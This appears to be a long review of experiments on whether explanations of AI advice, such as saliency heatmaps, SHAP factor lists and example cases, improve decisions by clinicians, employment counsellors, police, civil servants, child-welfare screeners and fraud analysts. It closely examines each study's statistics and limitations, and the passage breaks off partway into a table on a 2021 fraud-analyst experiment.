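| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps lost 2.3 points less than those who did not (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding). The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm, had no effect, or reversed more than half of the loss, but a full recovery is very unlikely. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

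Accuracy fell in the prediction-only arm mostly because clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have (lower specificity), and heatmaps did little to prevent this.

In the example of the 100 cases, explanations led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often. There is no sign of that here, since the heatmap group did slightly better with both kinds of model. The heatmaps had very little effect compared with the predictions. On these figures, AI advice without heatmaps would lower overall accuracy if the bias affected more than about 20% of patients. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. Both thresholds are rough because they combine several uncertain estimates and the biases were deliberately extreme.

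The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This trial is evidence against treating that review as a safeguard, at least when the explanation is a heatmap. The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were answering a web survey. They were also not radiologists, who might have been better at interpreting a heatmap that highlighted a collarbone. But they were the kind of clinicians who decide on treatment, so a hospital that relied on explanations to catch errors would often be relying on people like them.

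### Three answers per scan

The neurosurgeons in the next experiment were closer to being experts in their task. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recruited 35 of them across Canada, including 21 residents. They judged from 25 brain MRI scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered three times for each scan, first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a saliency map of the regions that had most influenced that prediction.

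The researchers had compared 16 ways of producing the map and chosen the one that best matched how the model behaved. This was a sensible precaution because such methods often disagree, and it makes an unfaithful map a less likely explanation for a poor result here than in most studies.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the map added. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The map's gain of 0.8 points is about 0.11 standard deviations, close to Haag's average of 0.09, so the effect may be real but too small to detect with 35 people. Whether or not they saw the map, neurosurgeons given the prediction were about as accurate as the AI alone, which was right on 88% of these scans.

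Jin and colleagues traced 759 individual decisions through all three stages. In 94 of them, the neurosurgeon was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 36 of those the neurosurgeon switched to the right answer after seeing the prediction. In another 50, the neurosurgeon was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in eight of those the neurosurgeon switched to the wrong answer. Relative AI reliance, as defined in the previous section, was 0.38 and relative self-reliance was 0.84, so these doctors mostly kept to their own opinion.

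After seeing the map they changed only 13 more answers:

| Change after seeing the map | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 6 |
| Dropped a wrong answer that the AI shared | 3 |
| Dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 2 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 2 |

The second row matters most for safety because it contains the errors that a second look at the AI's reasons should catch. The neurosurgeon and the AI were both wrong in 47 decisions before the map appeared and in 46 afterwards.

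One likely reason is that the neurosurgeons rarely wanted an explanation when they agreed with the AI. Before each map appeared, they answered a survey question about whether they wanted to check it. About two-thirds of them said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they said yes more often when their judgement differed from the AI's prediction. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it means they rarely check the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

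The maps were also a poor guide to whether the AI was right. Participants rated how closely each map matched their own clinical judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. A map for one correct prediction averaged 3.1, while a map for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7, although Jin and colleagues question whether that scan was labelled correctly. They blame the maps' lack of explicit reasons, context and descriptions of clinical features. A map can mark the edge of a tumour, but it can't show what about the edge suggested a glioblastoma. Written explanations, which other researchers have tried with radiologists, could describe those features.

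### How much clinicians differ

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used the same three stages but a richer explanation. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each stage. Clinicians normally work this out from measurements, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar. The model compared parts of each image with parts of images from its training data, and its explanations showed those training images with heatmaps. Combining example-based explanations with saliency maps in this way answers the objection that heatmaps show where the model responded but not what it responded to.

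| | Average error in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

The model's estimate made a large difference, but the further improvement with explanations could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.6). With ten people, the study could have detected only a large effect. The researchers also used a statistical test designed to compare separate groups, which can miss a change within the same people.

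Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the model's estimates 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed every time, with or without explanations, and one agreed only 29% of the time without them and 37% with them. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate.

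Nicolson and colleagues looked for factors that predicted who would benefit from explanations, such as age, clinical experience or attitude to AI, and found none. With a sample of ten, they could have detected only a very strong predictor. Only the opinions participants gave afterwards were related to the change in their estimates. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved. This suggests that participants could tell whether the explanations had helped, but a hospital can't use opinions given afterwards to decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

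It is also unclear how much of this variation the explanations caused. No group repeated the last stage with the model's estimates alone, so some people may have grown more or less willing to follow the model with practice. Earlier work by Yu and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues discuss, found that clinicians differ widely in how they respond to AI predictions even without explanations, and that years of experience do not clearly predict these differences. But expertise did seem to matter in a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where explanations could help doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays, while the specialists did not improve significantly.

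The explanations affected attitudes, but not as expected. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Trust did not change significantly, and if anything it fell. Participants ended the study less comfortable with using such a tool in their own practice than they had been at the start. Several found that the model's comparisons did not resemble the way they judged a scan, and one called the explanations "very confusing". Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, their reluctance to rely on it made their decisions less accurate. Even with explanations, underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance.

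### A box on the image or a typical case beside it

Clinicians may find one form of explanation more useful than another. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues asked 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six of them. Part of the study compared two forms of explanation. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the diagnosis, which the researchers called local explanations. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers called these global explanations, though in this report's terms they are closer to example-based ones.

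| | Diagnosis right when the AI was right | Diagnosis right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical case beside it | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes were clearly better when the advice was right, and doctors spent about four seconds less considering it. When the advice was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because only about a quarter of the 1,735 judgements involved wrong advice.

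The advantage of the boxes came largely from two cases. When the AI's advice was correct, 64% of doctors who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical fracture from another patient. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. In the other cases, the gap was nine percentage points or less. A box may help most when the abnormality is hard to find, because a typical case from another patient can't show where to look on this patient's X-ray.

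The boxes may have improved doctors' accuracy by leading them to accept the advice with less checking. Prinster and colleagues measured "simple trust", based on how quickly each doctor's diagnosis came into line with the advice, and found that boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. Checking less works well as long as the AI is usually right. On the figures in the table, boxes would give better results overall with any AI that was right more than about 25% of the time. That calculation does not account for the possibility that missing a collapsed lung is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

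When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical cases only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were particularly sceptical of low-confidence advice explained only by a typical case. Neither the form of explanation nor the AI's stated confidence significantly changed how useful the doctors said the advice was.

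No group in the experiment received the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the results can't show whether adding boxes made the advice more useful or adding typical cases made it less useful. Radiologists also drew the boxes and picked the typical cases by hand. Computed heatmaps would often be messier and might highlight clearly irrelevant areas, as those in the *JAMA* trial did.

### Explaining a dose

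Treatment advice is harder to check than a diagnosis. Someone can usually establish later whether a diagnosis was right, but competent doctors prescribe different doses for the same patient. Explanations might help by showing what a recommendation is based on.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) studied 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. A mannequin stood in for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and an experimenter played the nurse. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or unsafe recommendation from a fictional AI, and the doctors could change their prescription. Every recommendation came with four explanations, including feature importances and similar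 examples from the training data. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

The clinicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

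The doctors do seem to have been wary of some unsafe advice. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. Part of that gap may reflect how extreme the unsafe doses were, and there was no similar gap for fluid. The eye-tracking gives little reason to think the explanations made the doctors wary. They could have recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge, and the experiment had no comparison group without explanations.

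Afterwards they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but a doctor's rating of an explanation was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. In an earlier prescribing experiment, the same researchers had also found that reported usefulness poorly predicted what doctors did. These findings are a reason for caution about studies such as *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), in which psychologists at a Danish online clinic said in interviews that they appreciated seeing the features for and against each prediction because this resembled their own reasoning. The interviews could not show whether seeing those features would have improved their decisions.

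A study of insulin dosing by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did measure decisions, and its results are the most favourable of the studies described here. Its explanations are designed to address two complaints about ordinary feature lists. The first is that a list of single features hides the effect of combinations, as in the loan example. The insulin system therefore uses a method related to SHAP that gives pairs of features their own share of the prediction.

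The second complaint is that computed explanations can contradict medical knowledge, for instance by counting a rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and the researchers turned their objections into constraints on the method. The share of items that specialists judged entirely correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patient records, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the explanation as well. At least a week passed between rounds. A panel of specialists set the reference doses:

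| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With the dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with the whole system than alone, but adding the explanation to the dose did not significantly improve their decisions further. Most of the benefit came from the less experienced clinicians. The senior clinicians' doses barely changed, but confidence rose in both groups.

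The researchers also ran a small test with placebo explanations. For ten cases, they shuffled the features and their contributions, checked that the result made no medical sense, and showed it to the clinicians without telling them. The benefit weakened and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. So the content of the list mattered, as it did for the bird-watchers in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, and the earlier improvement was probably not just due to a third look. But the researchers' measure combined accuracy and confidence, so it is hard to tell how much the doses themselves got worse. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians sensibly becoming less confident when the explanation made no sense.

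Correcting explanations to match medical knowledge can also hide faults in the model. If the model lowered the dose because blood sugar had risen, an explanation that listed the rise as a reason for more insulin would still look right to a doctor. Sarpong and Commey's warning about judging saliency maps by their plausibility applies here too. The constraints may have made the lists more useful as reminders of what matters in dosing but less useful for detecting the model's errors. The shuffled lists do not settle this, because they accompanied the AI's ordinary recommendations. Testing it would require pairing a faulty dose with a faithful account of how the model reached it.

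### Why a review of 51 studies looks more favourable

So far, explanations have added little to AI advice, but one review seems at first to contradict this. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured an effect on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

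The main problem with the figure of 23 is that it combines studies that compared explanations with no AI and studies that compared them with AI without explanations. The neurosurgeon study is one of the 23 because of a rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Of those six points, 5.2 came from the prediction and 0.8, which was not significant, from the map. Other studies may have been counted as positive for the same reason, so it is unclear from the tally how many had a prediction-only arm and still found a benefit.

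Some of the 34 studies may not have measured decisions in the ordinary sense. The review also sorts its 51 studies by how close they came to clinical use, and describes 21 as having no diagnostic task or no measurement of behaviour. Only 30 studies remain, so at least four of the 34 must be among those 21.

The results for highlighted images are much less favourable where Ud Din and colleagues report a comparison with AI advice alone. Besides the neurosurgeons, they describe a 2023 study in which 16 orthopaedists diagnosed no more accurately when they saw coloured saliency maps as well as the AI's predictions. In a 2025 breast cancer study, 28 clinicians were less accurate when the system showed more detail about the tumour's location than when it gave its simplest advice.

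Study quality is a second possible explanation. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies at low risk of bias and about 60% at high risk. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer. Six of the eight low-risk studies are among the 34, but three of those were mainly about understanding, trust or satisfaction. The other three are the neurosurgeon study, the breast cancer study and a 2020 trial in which 45 emergency doctors saw AI predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses. None of the three studies shows that a heatmap made clinicians more accurate than the prediction alone.

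The effects of study quality and choice of baseline are hard to separate with so few studies, but the baseline probably matters more. The neurosurgeon study has a low risk of bias and still counts as a success for explanations, so stricter quality standards would not have corrected that entry. The review's ratings also depend heavily on size, since any study with fewer than ten clinicians counts as high-risk. A large study that compared an explained AI with no AI could get a good rating without showing whether the explanation helped.

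The studies may disagree less than they appear to. In the *JAMA* trial and the neurosurgeon, ultrasound and insulin studies, average results were slightly better with explanations than with advice alone. None of these studies was well suited to detecting an effect as small as Haag's, so all of them are compatible with a small true benefit. Such a benefit would not justify expecting clinicians to catch a bad model.

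The review is also less favourable on safety, which only six of its studies explicitly tested, for instance by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both successes used formats designed to make clinicians compare alternatives, such as similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. In one of the failures, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

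The review also omits some of the largest experiments. It does not include Prinster and colleagues' study or the *JAMA* trial, which had 457 clinicians, more than half as many as the 51 included studies combined (861). Because the review excluded explanations designed by hand, it also left out a 2023 mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. In that experiment, heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make radiologists less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

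## Do explanations help public officials decide?

At a European employment service, 79 of 156 counsellors saw six SHAP factors beneath each risk score. Wan and colleagues found that decisions got worse when one particular factor was on the list. Such a list might be more useful to a counsellor than to a doctor, who can look at the scan again if they doubt an AI's diagnosis. A counsellor can't wait a year to see whether someone is still out of work, but can at least compare the factors with what the candidate has told them.

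### Finding the belief that clashed with the model

The factor was a college degree. Nobody had asked the counsellors what they thought about degrees, so the researchers inferred their views from the decisions of the 77 counsellors who saw the risk score without the factors. The researchers used LASSO regression, which keeps only the characteristics that best predict a result.

The first regression selected nine characteristics associated with a high-risk prediction from the model. One was a college degree, although its coefficient (0.13) was much smaller than that for receiving a social integration subsidy (1.16). The second regression related characteristics to whether a counsellor lowered, kept or raised the model's rating. A degree had the largest coefficients, 0.46 for lowering and −0.39 for raising. So the model tended to rate graduates as high-risk, and counsellors tended to disagree.

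But a counsellor may lower a graduate's rating only because they think the model overestimates graduates' risk, not because they believe that degrees protect people from unemployment. For example, in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), candidates who received the subsidy were more likely than others to end up with a high rating, yet counsellors also tended to lower the model's rating for them. Part of the pattern is also mechanical, because a high rating can only go down. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since having a degree was only weakly associated with high predictions but strongly associated with lowered ratings.

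### What happened when the degree was on the list

Wan and colleagues analysed the 5,728 assessments in which the model predicted a high risk. They counted a final rating as correct if it was high and the candidate stayed unemployed for a year or more, or if it was lower and the candidate did not. They also knew which six factors the software would have listed for candidates in the comparison group, so they could compare similar candidates with and without the list.

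Showing the list lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the degree was not among the six factors, and by about 14 points when it was. The 95% confidence interval for this 10.4-point difference, calculated from the paper's standard error, is about 4.5 to 16.3 points.

Most of the extra loss came from cases in which the counsellor changed the model's rating. The table gives the effect of showing the six factors, calculated from the paper's regressions:

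| Effect of showing the factors | Degree not on the list | Degree on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the counsellor kept the high rating | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Accuracy when the counsellor lowered it | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |
| Confidence (1 to 5) when the counsellor kept it | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Confidence when the counsellor lowered it | +0.10 | −0.06 |

Counsellors who saw the degree on the list and kept the high rating became more confident, although they were no more accurate and possibly less accurate. Those who lowered the rating became less confident, which was appropriate.

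The regressions also suggest that counsellors had useful knowledge about graduates that was missing from the model. In the comparison group, which did not see the list, lowering a high rating was usually a mistake, and lowered ratings were 43 points less accurate than the ones counsellors kept. When the list would have included a degree, the gap was only 16 points, so these counsellors seem to have been fairly good at picking out the graduates who would find work. When counsellors could see the list, the gap in these cases grew to about 28 points.

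*Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about job seekers' prospects. An employment service therefore shouldn't treat every override as an error, or judge an explanation by how many overrides it prevents.

Wan and colleagues think that the list drew counsellors' attention to the disputed factor and away from everything else that mattered. Counsellors may have considered whether the model was right about graduates in general instead of thinking about the particular graduate. This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment did not measure attention. The separate results for kept and lowered ratings also need some caution, because the list may have influenced which ratings counsellors changed. If it did, the rows of the table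 compare somewhat different candidates. This problem doesn't affect the overall figure of 10.4 points.

### Six offices and a pandemic

Technical limits forced the researchers to randomise whole job centres instead of individual counsellors. Three of the six centres showed the factors, and those three could have been chosen in 20 ways. Even if the factors had no effect, the three centres that showed them would look worse than every other possible trio one time in 20. A test based on this randomisation therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, or 0.10 if it allows for effects in either direction. The paper reports p < 0.001 because it treats the 5,728 assessments as independent, and it mentions no correction for the centres they came from.

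The main result compares candidates within centres, which makes the design stronger than this description suggests. A centre with weaker counsellors would do worse with all its candidates, whether or not a degree was on the list, so the difference would cancel out. Wan and colleagues reported in 2022 that the two groups of counsellors were also similar in age, education, experience and gender, though not in how many candidates they saw each month. The result would be misleading mainly if graduates in particular had different prospects around the two sets of centres.

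The pandemic could have caused that kind of difference. The pilot ran until June 2020, and even the first candidates, who registered in October 2019, were still within their first year when COVID-19 arrived. Final ratings of high-risk candidates were about eight points more accurate in the first half of 2020 than in late 2019, as one would expect if a collapse in hiring made pessimistic predictions come true. The analysis adjusts for changes that affected every centre at once, but it can't adjust for local changes, such as an employer of graduates that stopped hiring.

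The counsellors also received no feedback on whether their ratings were right. With feedback, they might have learned when the model was right about graduates and when their own judgement was. The finding concerns only one disputed factor, so it provides little evidence about how often lists of factors contradict officials' beliefs, or whether other contradictions do similar harm.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) analysed the whole intervention and found that explanations barely affected the quality of decisions and slightly increased confidence. The harm may therefore have been limited to a minority of candidates, or gains elsewhere may have offset it.

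The experiment is still unusually valuable because officials made real decisions and the researchers later found out what happened to the candidates. It provides fairly good evidence that a disputed factor can do harm, but weak evidence about how much harm it does.

### When the factors look familiar

The 2022 paper examined the opposite situation, in which the list contains factors that counsellors already consider important. Wan and colleagues identified the seven characteristics most strongly associated with counsellors' final ratings, including age, the subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. They then compared lists containing at least four of the seven with lists containing none.

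The effect on confidence of showing the factors was 0.28 points higher (on the five-point scale) for the lists with at least four. Wan and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. They worry that when two candidates are at equally high risk but there is only one training place, it might go to the candidate whose factors happened to match the counsellor's own ideas.

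However, almost all of the difference came from the lists with no familiar factors, which lowered counsellors' confidence by 0.25 points. The lists with at least four familiar factors raised it by only 0.03 points.

The two papers' findings on confidence are also hard to reconcile. In the 2022 analysis, when counsellors lowered a rating, they were slightly more confident if the list included at least two of the factors that usually led them to do so. A college degree was one of those factors. In the 2024 analysis, a degree on the list reduced counsellors' confidence in lowered ratings. The papers used different sets of assessments, but they also classify a degree in opposite ways. The 2022 paper counts it as a match because counsellors care about it, while the 2024 paper counts it as a conflict because counsellors disagree with the model about whether it should raise or lower the rating.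 The findings on confidence are therefore less settled than the finding on accuracy.

### Advice that clashes with an officer's judgement

Officials can also disagree with the advice itself. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this in an online experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime they chose one of two places to go to help fence off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

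Interviews with other officers had shown which place most of them would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for example, they expected suspects to head for the motorway in a fast car. The system recommended either the place near the motorway or the other one, and half the time, roughly, it added a sentence of explanation, such as that robbers often escape by motorway. The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

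| Average trust | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement, by 0.38 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40), which was not statistically significant. They may have helped a little when the advice went against the officers' judgement, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

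Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that prior knowledge matters much more than explanations. The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so an explanation could matter as much as whether the advice matches the officer's own judgement. They also overstate how far officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought, since average trust in advice that went against the officers' judgement was above the midpoint of the scale.

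More importantly, officers' trust in the advice doesn't show whether it was right. The scenarios had no right answer, so we can't tell whether officers were wise to be wary of advice they disagreed with. An officer who knows how robbers escape should be sceptical of a system that sends the car elsewhere. Officers followed advice more often when they trusted it more, but the link was weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%. Trust was 0.38 points higher when the advice matched the officer's own view, which would raise the odds by only about 10% through trust alone.

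The explanations were short sentences that the researchers wrote with help from police officers. When the advice matched the officers' own judgment, the explanations contained only what the officers already knew. An explanation with new information, such as recent sightings of the car, might have had more effect.

### Officials after a scandal

Dutch officials had good reason to be wary of algorithms at the time. The tax authority had used one to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks, with nationality among its criteria. Staff reviewed the selected applications by hand, but the authority still wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with a migrant background. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

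A few weeks later, 1,345 Dutch civil servants took part in the last of three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. Participants had to decide which of three teachers would lose their job. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe. Some learned that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts. The researchers also varied whether the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch name or a Moroccan one. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed that teacher, with the civil servants below the citizens who had taken part in the second experiment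 a year earlier:

| | Score from an algorithm | Score from experts | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens (904) | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants (1,345) | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

(The comparison of names includes only participants of Dutch descent.)

Citizens followed the algorithm and the experts about equally, but were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, a difference that was only just significant in a one-sided test. Civil servants were less likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, and were also more sceptical of the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the scandal, which many participants mentioned unprompted. This seems likely, since civil servants who had not previously heard of public bodies using algorithms were about as willing to follow the algorithm as the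 experts. But the experiment did not test any civil servants before the scandal.

The scores came without explanations, so these experiments can't show what explanations would have added. But most participants in every group preferred the written evaluation to the score, which makes it harder to assume that officials defer to algorithms by default and need explanations to make them more critical. How officials respond to an explanation may likewise depend on recent events at their organisation, which would limit how long the results of any one experiment hold.

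Explanations could also address discrimination by telling the decision-maker how biased a recommendation may be. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this for parole decisions with 48 people recruited online. They decided without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation derived from a definition of fairness. According to the study, these explanations made decisions fairer. Unlike many studies, it compared explained advice with unexplained advice. But its participants were not judges. The researchers also simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the study tests how people respond to information about bias, not whether a real system could measure that bias reliably.

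### What child-welfare screeners wanted to see

Screeners at American child protection agencies decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. If they miss a real case, a child may go on suffering, while an unnecessary investigation can cause a family lasting distress. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with these decisions. The model scored each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Teams normally spent five to ten minutes on a case.

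In a practice session with the score alone, the teams tended to ignore it when it disagreed with their own view. They said that they would like to know why the model had given a particular score. The researchers then designed five kinds of explanation and asked the screeners about each. Thirteen screeners later tried four of them on invented data attached to real case descriptions, and reported which had helped in 73 case analyses:

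| Explanation | Found helpful in |
|---|---|
| SHAP factors for this case | 91.8% |
| Characteristics of past cases with the same score, and how many ended in removal | 20.5% |
| What-if tool for changing the facts of the case | 16.4% |
| Overall importance of each factor in the model | 0% |
| Individual similar cases from the past | Not tested |

The researchers left out similar past cases because the screeners were worried about them. Their training discourages screeners from deciding a case by its resemblance to an earlier one, which they said can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. This could happen because removal from home is partly the agency's own decision, so a similar case that ended in removal shows what colleagues did but not whether they were right. If screeners investigate more families because the agency removed children from similar families before, the records will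 soon contain more such removals. Example-based explanations are easier to defend in medicine, where a biopsy can often show independently whether the earlier patient had cancer. County officials still thought past cases could help them investigate odd predictions afterwards.

The screeners also worried that someone who changed a fact in the what-if tool and saw the score fall might think that changing the same fact in real life would make the child safer. The model could not show this. The screeners thought the tool would suit supervisors reviewing decisions better than teams making them.

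The SHAP factors were popular partly because they resembled how the teams already worked. Screeners usually list "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weigh them against each other, so the researchers adopted those terms and offered a side-by-side view. They also cut the list to ten factors by default, since the original showed more than 400. But the SHAP page opened first, and busy people may not have looked much further.

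Some factors made no sense to the screeners even when described in plain language. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the risk score, and could not imagine how that protected a child. As with the college degree, the model may have used a real pattern in the records, perhaps one created by how staff fill in forms.

Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether any of the explanations improved decisions, and because the data were invented, there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. When screeners explained why they had trusted a prediction, the most common specific reason was that the score agreed with their intuition. Selten and colleagues found something similar with the police.

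In *making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, the project's senior author, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, draws the lesson that experts care less about how the model works than about why its prediction differs from their intuition. That is a sensible question, but a list of factors only partly answers it, because it names the disputed factor without explaining why it is linked to the prediction. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors why a degree might be associated with a higher risk, and giving them feedback on past cases.

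### Officials who learn from a prediction but misuse it

Even an official who understands and believes a prediction may not use it as intended. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes a field experiment at the employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, with data from October 2013 to February 2014. A model predicted how long each of 3,183 job seekers would be unemployed. The 86 caseworkers first recorded their own estimates, then saw the model's prediction for a random half of their cases.

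This design avoids two weaknesses of the six-office experiment. Each caseworker handled cases with and without predictions, so differences between offices could not distort the comparison. Caseworkers also stated their own estimates in advance, so the researchers did not have to infer caseworkers' beliefs from their changes to the model's ratings.

The canton wanted caseworkers to give more support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Instead, when the model predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers left unemployment sooner. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

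Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors monitor how quickly people find work, and a caseworker can normally blame a slow case on a difficult job market or a weak CV. That excuse is less convincing once the model has predicted a quick return to work. The theory fits the results, including the finding that caseworkers did not give promising job seekers extra attention when they had only their own estimates. But the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so it did not test the theory directly.

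Caseworkers in Fribourg saw no explanation of the prediction. If Arni and Körtner are right about the cause, a list of the factors behind the prediction would probably not have helped much, and it might have made matters worse by giving supervisors more detailed reasons to call a case easy.

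## Do feature lists help fraud analysts?

Fraud analysts' errors are easier to count than employment counsellors' errors, because an online shop eventually learns about much of the fraud it let through when the owners of stolen cards dispute the charges. Each error also has a cost in money. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, helped run two experiments. Both used the same three professional analysts, the same online retailer and the same three ways of computing a feature-based explanation. The 2021 experiment suggested that seeing the model's score made analysts' decisions worse and that adding explanations undid much of the harm. The 2024 experiment found no harm from the score and no benefit from the explanations.

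The retailer's model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders below 500 (82.1%) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts mostly review the orders in between, where the model is least certain. Their screen shows over 100 details, such as the addresses, the location of the buyer's computer and the history of the card. The explanation adds the six features that moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

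The three methods are LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP is the fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter traces an order's path down each tree and credits each change in the prediction to the feature the tree tested at that point.

### Half the orders fraudulent

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested fraud analysts in three stages. The analysts first saw only the order data (200 orders), then the data and the score (another 200), and then the data, the score and an explanation (300 for each method). They could approve or decline each order. The researchers chose the orders so that about half were fraudulent, and judged decisions mainly by plain accuracy.

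| 2021 experiment | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
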